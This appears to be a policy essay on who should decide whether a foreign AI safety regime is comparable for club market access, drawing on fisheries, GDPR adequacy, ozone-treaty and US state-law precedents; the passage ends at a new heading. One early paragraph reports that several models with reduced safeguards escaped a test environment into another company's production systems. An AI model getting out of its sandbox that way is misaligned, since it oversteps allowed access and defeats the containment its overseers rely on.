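# Who should decide whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable: importing states, club bodies, peer review or AI safety institutes

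## What has to be decided when a club judges a foreign AI regime?

An AI safety club is a group of countries that share AI safety requirements and give one another better market access than outsiders get. An outsider that wants the same access has to show that its own regime is good enough. A regime is a country's AI safety rules, the authorities that apply them, and those authorities' record of applying them. The usual standard is comparability, which means that the foreign regime achieves about the same protection as the club's own, though its rules may differ in form. A finding is the formal decision on whether a regime is comparable, and the adjudicator is whoever makes it.

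Four parties could plausibly decide whether a foreign regime is comparable. The importing state can decide alone, under its own law. A club body, such as a permanent secretariat or an expert committee, can decide for all the members. Officials of other states can examine the regime in a peer review, as they do at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Or the decision can go to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI models and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

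### Why a club would judge whole regimes

Companies can move, and so can their research. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, a warning that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats as one of the standard arguments against regulating at all. A club turns the argument round. If AI from weakly regulated countries gets worse access to the members' markets, moving to such a country pays less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies on these lines, with access to the largest markets conditional on verifiable safety standards and border measures against uncertified services. The reasoning is that of a prisoner's dilemma: each country is tempted to skimp on safety checks to keep up with its rivals, and a large enough bloc of buyers can change what skimping earns. (The same paper concedes that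 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have already put a good deal of potential harm beyond any border.)

If a club tested every imported model itself instead of judging countries, it would miss dangers that arise before a model is exported. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude from this incident that much of the near-term risk lies in how developers contain and deploy their models, and that rules about public release give this too little attention. An importing country that inspected only finished products would not have detected the incident. It depends on the authorities where the developer works to oversee such risks,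 which is a reason to assess those authorities.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives three purposes for deliberately making countries' rules consistent: easier trade, lower barriers for new firms, and less shopping around for lenient regulators. These benefits are a reason for a club to accept rules unlike its own, because a club that required identical statutes would get them only among countries willing to copy its law. It would also turn away some countries that protect people just as well by other means.

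### Where things stand in December 2026

As of December 2026, no AI club of this kind is known to exist. No known AI law or agreement makes market access depend on a finding about the seller's home regime, although some US state AI laws contain loosely related equivalence clauses.

Governments also control access in other ways. Recital 22 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the Act to providers established abroad that intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. A Canadian company that does so answers to EU law directly, and the EU doesn't have to assess Canadian law. The United States has used export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and model weights, with eighteen close allies on the best terms. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. The tiers determined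 who could buy American AI, and they were based on alliances and arms embargoes, not the quality of each country's safety rules. Domestically, six companies signed a one-page safety agreement at the White House in late September 2026, but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

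The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission want mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, the signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. The same month, the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relayed a Financial Times report. This agreement is among a select group, but its subject is supply security.

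The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a China-led assessment of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for "mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement". Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each party accepts the other's tests, certificates or inspections. Because the indicator combines three kinds of arrangement, it does not establish that any of the 24 countries has a procedure for judging a foreign regime.

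So most of the evidence about who should decide has to come from trade, data protection, finance, aviation, medicines and environmental treaties, where governments have judged one another's rules for decades. Proposals made for AI, such as an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, have not been put into practice.

### Three questions inside one finding

To reach a finding, the adjudicator has to make three separate decisions: what the foreign law requires, whether the authorities apply it, and what access should follow.

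Reading the law is a job for lawyers, who can mostly work from public texts. Checking practice is more like an investigation and requires inspection files, staff numbers, past cases and conversations with people who may not want to talk. Deciding how much access to grant is a policy choice, so two adjudicators could agree on every fact about a regime and still disagree about access. A club can admit a country fully, admit only some kinds of model, or admit the country on trial and review the decision in a year.

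A hypothetical case shows that these questions can have different answers. A club requires every regime to have independent evaluation of frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability at the time) before release, a regulator that can block a release, and incident reporting. Country B applies, and its statute contains all three, but its regulator has never blocked a release.

Country B passes quickly if it is judged only on the text of its law. The regulator's unused power to stop a dangerous model is harder to interpret. Developers may fix dangerous models early because they know the regulator could stop them, in which case the power works but its effect doesn't show in the statistics. Alternatively, the regulator may have too few people who would recognise a dangerous model, or it may recognise one and not dare to stop a national champion. To tell these explanations apart,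 an adjudicator would want to know whether the regulator has ever asked for changes or a delay, what happened when an outside evaluator last reported something serious, and how many of the regulator's staff can understand such a report. None of this is in the statute, and an adjudicator who is still unsure after investigating has to decide on access anyway.

### How far real regimes differ

Country B is an easy case in one respect, which is that it has all three elements in law. Hardly anyone does. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, went through the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and found 382 of them in 101 instruments. Only 85,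 or 22%, sit in binding law. The EU and Brazil hold more than half of the 85 between them, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. (France and Germany are among the ten, since their binding rules come from the EU.)

Existing regimes look weaker still when measured against the invented club's three requirements. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which six are binding. Two of the six, one in the EU and one in South Korea, require the company that built the model to evaluate it. Ninety of the 136 allow or prescribe self-assessment. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute is nearly the opposite of Country B's regulator: it tests frontier models in earnest, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory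 mandate. Ten jurisdictions impose no incident-reporting duty of their own, and only three reporting provisions in the sample combine a deadline with a consequence for missing it.

Two regimes may impose what sounds like the same duty on different models. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but lets the developer argue otherwise. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below Korea's threshold. An adjudicator who checked only whether both regimes require risk assessment would miss this difference.

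The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison that runs to June 2026, covers part of the American side. It compares six US state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, companies' 2024 Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them call for developers to adopt and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce risks. They differ on what counts as a catastrophe. The current state bills set high thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts harms such as rights violations and environmental harm. They also differ on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, while legislators in California and New York added it to their bills and then removed it.

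The EU AI Act does not require an outside test before release either. On a literal reading of the invented club's first requirement, the EU fails, although it has the strongest binding regime in the mapping. Its defenders would answer that the AI Office can evaluate models itself and order one off the market. An adjudicator has to judge whether those powers make up for the missing test, because a checklist cannot settle that question.

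Legal texts can also mislead about how much force a rule has. The mapping lists no binding law for Japan, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's non-binding guidance on AI risks its licence. Country B could be the reverse, with binding law but lax practice. The mapping cannot settle such cases because it records what instruments require and, apart from a few interviews and expert reviews, has no evidence of what happens. Its categories also come partly from the EU's own Act, so they somewhat favour the EU.

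### Two ways to be wrong

An adjudicator can accept a regime that is too weak (false acceptance) or refuse one that is good enough (false refusal), and the two errors harm different people.

If a club wrongly accepts a foreign regime, the public in its member countries is exposed to the danger, and its own developers must compete with firms that avoided the expense of stricter rules. If it wrongly refuses one, developers in the refused country lose sales and customers inside the club lose a product. Events in June 2026 give some idea of the customers' loss, although in that case the exporting government restricted access. The US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski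 describe businesses in allied countries that had built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task, without warning or contractual remedy. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July.

A wrongful refusal is also easier to notice than a false acceptance. The refused developer knows at once what it has lost and has every reason to complain. The victims of a false acceptance may not learn of it until something goes wrong, and nobody can identify them beforehand.

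The choice of adjudicator matters because two adjudicators can agree on how likely a regime is to be too weak and still disagree on whether to accept it. Let p be the probability that Country B's regime is too weak, and suppose that a false acceptance does k times as much harm as a false refusal. If the harm of a false refusal is 1, admitting Country B has an expected harm of p × k, and refusing it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Admission is therefore better only if p is below 1/(1 + k), which is 25% when k is 3 and 10% when k is 9. If two adjudicators both put p at 20%, the one who sets k at 3 will admit Country B and the one who sets it at 9 will refuse. These values are made up, and nobody can measure k precisely. But every adjudicator acts on some value of k, stated or not, and a ministry that answers to frightened voters is unlikely to share the value of a diplomat who has to face Country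 B at the next meeting.

### Five tests for an adjudicator

The expertise needed to make a finding is the ability to read the foreign law, find out whether the authorities apply it, and tell a rigorous evaluation of a frontier model from a superficial one.

The adjudicator's legitimacy depends on who accepts its right to decide. The refused country must accept it, at least grudgingly, and so must the public that will live with the models the club lets in.

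Capture occurs when a company, a state or the adjudicator's own government skews the judgment towards its own interests. An adjudicator resists capture to the extent that its funding, membership and procedures make this difficult.

Appeal rights determine whether a refused country or company can have the finding reviewed by someone other than the original adjudicator, on what grounds, and how far the reviewer can change it.

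Speed covers both the time from application to finding and the time needed to revise a finding after the regime or the models change. It conflicts especially with expertise, because an adjudicator would learn far more from interviewing Country B's inspectors than from rereading the statute, but the interviews could take months.

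## How does an importing state decide on its own?

In a unilateral finding, a single importing state, or the EU acting as one, decides under its own law whether a foreign regime is comparable. This needs no treaty and no other government's consent, so it is the easiest kind to set up. The most complete procedures in use cover seafood and personal data, and the closest AI example comes from three US states.

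### Seafood and marine mammals

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act bars imports of fish caught with methods that accidentally kill or seriously injure more whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals than US standards allow. NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, applies the ban through comparability findings, for which a foreign government must show that its programme for protecting these animals is "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one. The agency completed its first full round of findings in 2025, nine years after it wrote the rule. *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (Cole, 2025), a memo from the head of the agency's international office, explains how the agency made the findings.

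The agency first used import data and governments' answers about their fleets to list about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations, which it sorted into two groups. About 1,400 had more than a remote likelihood of killing or injuring marine mammals, and the other 1,100 faced a lighter test. Where a government supplied too little information, the agency put the fishery in the riskier group.

Governments, not fishing companies, apply by entering evidence in an online database: the gear and fishing areas, the marine mammals present and their numbers, how many are killed or injured each year, monitoring programmes, measures to reduce the deaths, and copies of the relevant laws. A government that has never surveyed its dolphins can use estimates from a table the agency compiled from published research.

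The database then compares deaths with a limit for each stock (a population of one species). A government may calculate the limit by its own method. Otherwise the database uses the American formula:

limit = minimum population × recovery factor × half the maximum yearly growth rate

Suppose a stock has at least 2,000 dolphins, a recovery factor of 0.5 and a maximum growth rate of 4% a year. The limit uses half the maximum growth rate, so it is 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 20 deaths a year. If three fisheries kill 8, 7 and 9 dolphins in a year, the total of 24 is over the limit, although no single fishery is.

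This arithmetic was only part of the decision. Staff first asked whether the country prohibited deliberate killing of marine mammals in commercial fishing, or could reliably certify that its exports weren't caught that way. A country that could show neither was refused. For the riskier fisheries, staff also asked whether the government monitored deaths, tried to reduce them and focused on its most dangerous fisheries, as the US programme does. They worried most about high-risk gear, such as gillnets, in waters with endangered animals and no protective measures.

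Nearly all the governments facing a refusal received a letter giving reasons in December 2024 or January 2025, and could send evidence in reply. Cole then put the recommendations to the head of the agency on a form with three options: concur, do not concur, or "Let's discuss". The agency head's agreement was enough to settle access for all 135 nations.

NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* reports refusals for 240 fisheries from 46 nations, or about one fishery in ten. Of those nations, 34 won approval for some of their fisheries and 12 lost access for all of them, including four that had never applied. Another 89 nations won approval for all their fisheries. The import bans began on 1 January 2026, and the findings last until the end of 2029. Under the customs procedure announced through the Cargo Systems Messaging Service,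 a shipment from an affected nation under a listed product code needs a signed certificate of admissibility.

The partial refusals affect far more trade than the total ones. The eight nations that applied and failed outright sold $12.8 million of seafood to the United States in 2024. The 34 with mixed results sold $11.8 billion, of which the agency linked roughly $3.6 billion to refused fisheries. If the agency could judge only whole countries, it would have had to either ban all of that trade or overlook the refused fisheries. An AI club could avoid that choice by admitting only some kinds of model from a country.

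Refused nations can reapply at any time. By July 2026 Grenada, New Caledonia, Ireland and Suriname had moved up to full approval. That left 93 nations with full approval, 32 with partial approval and ten with none. The agency also reversed its refusals of swimming crab from Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam after a court told it to reconsider, though it refused the Philippines again. Some of these changes may reflect better protection, but others may reflect only better paperwork.

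The procedure is weakest at checking what countries do in practice, because it relies on documents, mostly from the applicant. The agency deferred to each nation's interpretation of its own laws and disregarded outside information that arrived outside the formal comment periods. Many governments lacked the money or expertise to collect good data, so staff drew what they considered reasonable conclusions from the data available. A procedure like this would have trouble with Country B, the invented applicant whose regulator has never blocked a model. An agency judging AI regimes would also have less to measure than one judging fisheries, where observers on boats can count dead dolphins. Nobody has an agreed count of narrowly avoided AI catastrophes, or a formula for how many are acceptable.

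The agency also had to decide how much protection the United States itself provides. The country has hundreds of fisheries but only six formal plans for reducing these deaths, covering 32 stocks, and US law doesn't require the agency to close a fishery when deaths exceed the limit. Cole therefore used the measures that the agency requires of American fleets as the standard, with all their gaps. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group that competes with the imports, complains in *Marine Mammal Protection Act* that foreign fleets got weaker standards than domestic ones. Every importer of AI would face the same argument. An importer whose own regulator has never blocked a release can hardly refuse Country B because Country B's regulator has never blocked one.

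### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data abroad. Under Article 45, the European Commission can find that a country's protection is adequate, meaning "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. Companies may then send data there without further permission. A finding can cover only part of a country. Canada's applies to commercial organisations, and the American one adopted in 2023 applies only to companies that have joined a special framework.

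The GDPR gives a country no right to an assessment. The Commission chooses its candidates, and in 2017 it announced that it would consider trade ties, the volume of data flows and the political relationship, among other things. Article 45 then sets out what it must examine:

- the rule of law, human rights, and the data protection rules and their application
- the access that police and intelligence services have to personal data
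- people's ability to enforce their rights, including in court
- whether an independent regulator exists, has enough power and works effectively
- the country's international commitments
- the rules on passing data to yet another country

The Commission writes a draft finding and sends it to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The Board's opinion brings in people who enforce this kind of law every day, but it doesn't bind the Commission. In December 2018 the Board raised a number of concerns about the draft finding on Japan, and the Commission adopted the finding the next month. (Japan had agreed to extra binding rules for data arriving from Europe.)

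A committee of member-state officials votes on the draft before the Commission can adopt it. Approval takes a qualified majority, at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority votes against the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it unless it wins on appeal to a higher committee. If neither side gets a qualified majority, the Commission can usually adopt a data finding unless a simple majority of states is opposed. Under the EU's general rules for such votes, however, the same result blocks a measure that protects human health or safety at that stage. If the EU used this procedure for AI safety, a finding might therefore need active support from most governments, which a data finding does not.

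The Commission must monitor each country continuously and review each finding at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the finding as far as necessary, and in urgent cases it can do so with immediate effect. It must also open talks with the country about fixing the problem. In January 2024 it finished reviewing eleven findings inherited from the EU's older data protection law and kept them all. By then the courts had struck down two findings, both about the United States, and the Commission had withdrawn none. All eleven regimes may have deserved to pass, but withdrawing a finding is also awkward once thousands of companies have built their business on it.

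A country without an adequacy finding is better off than one with a banned fishery. Companies can still send it data under other safeguards, such as contract clauses approved by the Commission, though this takes more legal work. An AI club could likewise admit models from refused countries after testing each one. Wrongly refusing a country would then do less damage, so the importer could be stricter when judging its regime.

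### Three state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models that requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. Under each law, a state agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as "substantially equivalent", and a developer can then follow it instead of the state's own requirement. These clauses cover only US federal rules, so no agency can use them to recognise the rules of the EU, South Korea or any other foreign government.

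The wording differs between the California text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, consulting the attorney general |
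| Is designation required? | No, the office "may" designate | No, the office "may" designate | Yes, the agency "shall" designate |
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, the safety framework and audits |
| State deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Must the federal rule require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
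| What the developer must do | Declare its intent and meet the federal standard | The same, and send the state copies of its federal incident reports | Declare its intent through the agency's process and meet the federal standard |

Illinois's law says the agency "shall" designate a federal rule, but the agency can designate only a rule that meets every condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* highlights the audit condition, which the other two states don't have. The agency can't designate any federal rule until one requires independent audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's.

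As of December 2026, no state is known to have designated a federal rule. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a comparison published in September by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats designation as a future step because Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI law. In November, California's governor was still complaining of a lack of meaningful federal oversight. That is a partisan judgment, but it hardly suggests the state was about to designate a federal rule. We can therefore study how the clauses are designed, but not yet how an agency uses them.

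The way these clauses handle enforcement would suit an AI club. In all three states, a developer that declares its intent and then fails to meet the federal standard has violated state law, so the state can act against the developer even if federal officials do nothing. The agency therefore compares only what the two sets of rules require and doesn't have to investigate how well federal officials enforce theirs. This approach could also give force to federal guidance that was originally voluntary.

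An importing country could borrow this approach by letting a foreign developer follow its home country's rules and penalising the developer for breaking them. That would reduce the damage from misjudging the home regulator, but only if the importer found out about violations. New York's requirement to send copies of incident reports helps with that, but it would not reveal an incident that a developer had hidden from both governments.

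Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly came closer to accepting a foreign regime. It would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy certain duties by agreeing to be bound by safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. The legislature itself would have judged the EU rules good enough once, in the statute, without assigning an agency to revisit that judgment when the EU changed them.

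### Control, and what it costs

A unilateral finding makes it clear who is responsible. If NOAA Fisheries allows imports from a fishery that drowns endangered porpoises, Americans know which agency to blame, and Congress can change its instructions or its budget. An importing government also has a political reason to err towards refusal, because voters can punish it for wrongly accepting a foreign regime, while the foreign developers it refuses have no vote.

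Control over a large market also makes other governments cooperate. All but four of the 135 nations applied to NOAA Fisheries, many of them with few staff to spare, because Americans import about $25 billion of edible seafood a year. A country of five million people could design an equally good questionnaire and get few replies, and a developer might stop selling there.

Small states would struggle to assess the answers too. Even NOAA Fisheries, with its own marine scientists, found the first round much more complex and time-consuming than it had expected. Nine of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have no body that evaluates AI. A small importer could copy a larger one's findings. Britain did something similar when it left the EU and carried over the EU's list of countries with adequate data protection. Copying saves a lot of work, but the small state also adopts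 the larger one's criteria and tolerance for risk, and may not hear of doubts the larger state's officials had.

When several importers do their own assessments, they repeat one another's work. If ten club members each judge twenty outside regimes, they need 200 assessments, where a shared adjudicator would need twenty. Each outside state has to answer ten sets of questions, and its regulators may have to give ten rounds of interviews about the same inspection files. Members could avoid much of this repetition by sharing the files and still deciding separately, but they could still disagree.

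### When importers disagree

The three state laws show how importers can reach conflicting findings without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days but did not require audits. California's own deadline is fifteen days, so its office could designate the federal rule. New York's office would have difficulty calling ten days equivalent to 72 hours. Illinois's agency would have to refuse to designate it because it lacks audits. These states worked from nearly the same template, and countries' rules differ much more, as the EU's and South Korea's computing thresholds show.

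An importer can also change the standard it compares other regimes against. In November 2026, a California government report recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If California broadened its reporting duty, an unchanged federal rule that had qualified before might no longer qualify, and the state would then have to revoke the designation.

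Importing states sometimes disagree about how rules might change. By the end of 2020, Britain had found EU financial rules equivalent in a range of areas, while the EU had given Britain only two findings, both temporary. British financial law was still largely EU law, but the EU wanted to know how far Britain meant to depart from it. An importing state would face the same uncertainty about a country whose AI law is strong today but whose next government has promised to repeal it.

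Because importers can reach conflicting findings, an outside country can't rely on passing once. Suppose each of ten importers has a 10% chance of misjudging Country B's regime, and their errors are independent. If the regime is good enough, the chance that all ten accept it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it is too weak, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 65%. Importers who read one another's findings would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would disagree less often but would be more likely to all be wrong.

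If one club member wrongly accepts a foreign AI safety regime as comparable, every member may be exposed. A company in the member state that accepted Country B's regime could build one of Country B's models into a product and sell that product in the nine member states that refused. The GDPR addresses a similar problem by requiring the Commission to check a country's rules on sending data onward to other countries. Club members that decide separately would need a comparable rule on resale, but customs officers can't inspect a model running on a server abroad the way they inspect a shipment of crab.

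## Could a central body of the club decide?

A club body makes a single finding that applies in every member state. Country B, the invented applicant whose regulator has never blocked a release, would answer one set of questions, and a company could not avoid a refusal by setting up in the most lenient member state. But each member gives up the final decision on which foreign AI its own public is exposed to. How much control it gives up depends on who makes the decision within the body.

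### Staff, experts or a vote

The quickest arrangement is for a permanent secretariat to decide. Its staff collect the files, interview the applicant's regulators and issue the finding. They learn from each case and can treat applicants consistently. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, write that a permanent secretariat independent of the members appears to make an international organisation more credible, legitimate and effective.

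Because the staff are independent, voters in a member state can't remove them if they admit Country B and one of its models then does harm there. Yet governments can still pressure the staff's bosses, and such pressure helped to discredit the World Bank's country rankings.

A committee of outside experts would be better than career officials at telling a rigorous evaluation from a superficial one. But the technical expertise is largely in a small number of private organisations, as Trager and colleagues point out, so many of the best-qualified candidates would come from companies with a stake in the result. Balancing the seats may help. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic chambers. Experts also tend to have other jobs, so the committee will either be slow or depend on its staff to read some of the material.

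The members can also keep the decision and vote on a report from the staff. Governments are more likely to carry out a decision they took part in, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose again that each of ten members has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a regime.

| What it takes to admit a regime | Chance of admitting a good one | Chance of admitting a weak one |
|---|---|---|
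| Approval by any one member | Almost 100% | 65% |
| Approval by at least six members | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| Approval by all ten | 35% | Practically zero |

On these numbers, a majority vote is far better than either unanimity or separate findings whose effects spread from one member to the next. The advantage disappears if the members don't judge for themselves. If all ten follow a staff report that has a 10% chance of being wrong, the vote also has a 10% chance of being wrong. Governments also vote for reasons unrelated to safety. A member hoping to sell fighter jets to Country B may vote to find its regime comparable in order to help the sale.

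### Exemptions under the ozone treaty

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, already vote on something close to comparability. Article 4 restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Paragraph 8, which UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* (1992) restates, lets members trade with an outside country if the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all member states, determines that the country fully complies with the treaty's controls on the chemicals and on trade. The country must also have submitted data that prove its compliance.

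Colombia got such an exemption in November 1992. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/17B* records that Colombia was in full compliance and had sent its data to the secretariat and then to the Meeting. The exemption began on 1 January 1993, about five weeks after the Meeting, and was to last until the treaty entered into force for Colombia.

Twenty years later the Meeting used the same paragraph to exempt seven countries from the trade ban: Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua. All seven belonged to the Protocol but had not ratified its Beijing Amendment, which extended the ban to more chemicals. The Meeting based its decision, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, on data the countries had reported, and the exemption took effect on 1 January 2013.

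Before such votes, the Implementation Committee, made up of ten member states, has examined outsiders' data, but it has no power to decide. When a member is suspected of breaking the rules, the committee's report must reach the other members at least six weeks before the Meeting that decides what to do, according to UNEP Ozone Secretariat documents.

The Meeting has also given countries provisional access. Under another decision about the Beijing Amendment, a country was exempt from the trade ban for a limited period if it announced that it intended to ratify, certified its own compliance and submitted data, which it had to update by 31 March 2005. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat says it passed these data to the Implementation Committee and the members. A club could do the same for an AI regime whose written rules look sound, granting access that lapses on a fixed date unless the members renew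 it.

The ozone precedent is weaker on the harder question of whether a different kind of rule protects people as well, because the Meeting only asked whether outsiders already kept the members' own rules. The Meeting could also work from tonnes of chemicals produced, imported and exported. Country B could fill in a similar form about its AI law honestly without explaining why its regulator has never used its main power. Colombia and the countries admitted provisionally were also in the process of joining the treaty, so the Meeting risked little by being generous. An AI club would have to judge countries that want market access but do not intend to join.

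### An International AI Organization

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the same paper by Trager and colleagues, whose twelve authors include two from Microsoft. They want states to found an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and leave individual companies and models to national regulators. It would cover only civilian AI. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the organisation's minimum standards in law and show that its authorities can reliably enforce them.

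The authors sketch one possible set of standards, based on three kinds of licence:

- for developing and deploying models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations
- for companies that train models above a set size, which must show that their systems are secure and that they have followed earlier rules
- for data centres above a set capacity, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which may not supply computing power to unlicensed companies or projects

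Before building a model, a developer would have to describe its training data, procedures and hardware to the national regulator. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The IAIO would probably also assess results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for controls on money laundering.

IAIO staff would audit national regulators, and the regulators would inspect companies. The paper suggests that the organisation's governing body could elect the staff to limited terms, with regional quotas. A country too small to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, while keeping the power to punish them. This would save small states a lot of money, but the IAIO would then be certifying regimes that relied on its own inspectors, and it could hardly fail one without admitting that those inspectors had done poor work.

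The paper's main reason for this division of labour is secrecy. A thorough safety inspection may expose algorithms and training methods that a company's rivals, or their governments, would want. The home regulator can act as a "firewall" by inspecting the company itself and passing on only what the certifiers need. The paper also argues that national regulators can respond to a violation faster than an organisation that has to refer cases to the United Nations Security Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear violations.

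Setting the standards could still reveal secrets. Suppose a company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. A threshold of 10^24 operations should then fall to 10^23, but the IAIO can't know this unless somebody reveals that the advance exists. (The 10^24 example dates from 2023. The EU's current threshold is ten times higher, and South Korea's is a hundred times higher.) The paper suggests borrowing from the IAEA, which receives national intelligence through private briefings to its director general and a few staff bound by confidentiality. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why it is needed. The paper concedes that such a recommendation would persuade fewer people, and that some states would still keep quiet.

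The IAIO's members, rather than the IAIO itself, would impose penalties. They would ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions", and could stop selling advanced chips to those jurisdictions. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes a basic version, in which each member chooses whether to impose these restrictions, and a strong version, in which a country must write them into its own law before it can get a certificate.

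The strong version addresses a familiar problem with sanctions, which is that every country would rather let another bear the cost. If the ban is already law everywhere, it stays in force unless governments organise to avoid it. But the strong version takes more political will to start. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a country with a key market left, others might follow until only the basic version, or nothing, survived.

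A ban on whole supply chains would be hard to apply in either version. It could cover a washing machine because an engineer in a certified country used an uncertified model to write part of its software, and a customs officer could not tell this from the finished machine. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and says trade controls would have to develop further. A narrower ban on selling access to the models themselves would be easier to police but would leave out much of what the models produce.

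The paper cites aviation as evidence that such systems work. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better training account for an unknown share of that improvement, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of audits. The paper also cites a more relevant study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely than others to have their intended effects.

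### What became of the idea

In September 2024, scientists from China and the West discussed the link between safety and trade at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice. The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body that brings national AI safety authorities together. The body would first make sure that states adopt a few basic measures, such as registering models, and could later set standards for verifying that states enforce their safety rules. The statement mentions "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards" as one possible incentive.

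The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a country complies. Its signatories ask states to work towards mutual recognition of their safety frameworks, which could mean one central decision or many bilateral ones. The signatories could also agree more easily than their governments could, since none of them had to give up a market.

The same month, Belfield (2024) proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that an International AI Agency certify countries' rules for frontier models. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. This could work because officials can stop chips at a border, and only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in making them. The plan assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. Belfield says that large algorithmic improvements, or better ways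 of spreading training over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

More recent proposals have gone through the United Nations. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (January 2026) lists a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" among six results that the UN's new series of talks on AI should deliver. It projects that the work will extend over the first two rounds. In September, as Stanciuc reported, the leaders of 21 countries raised the possibility of an oversight body, but they did not create one.

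### Why America still rates other countries' aviation regulators

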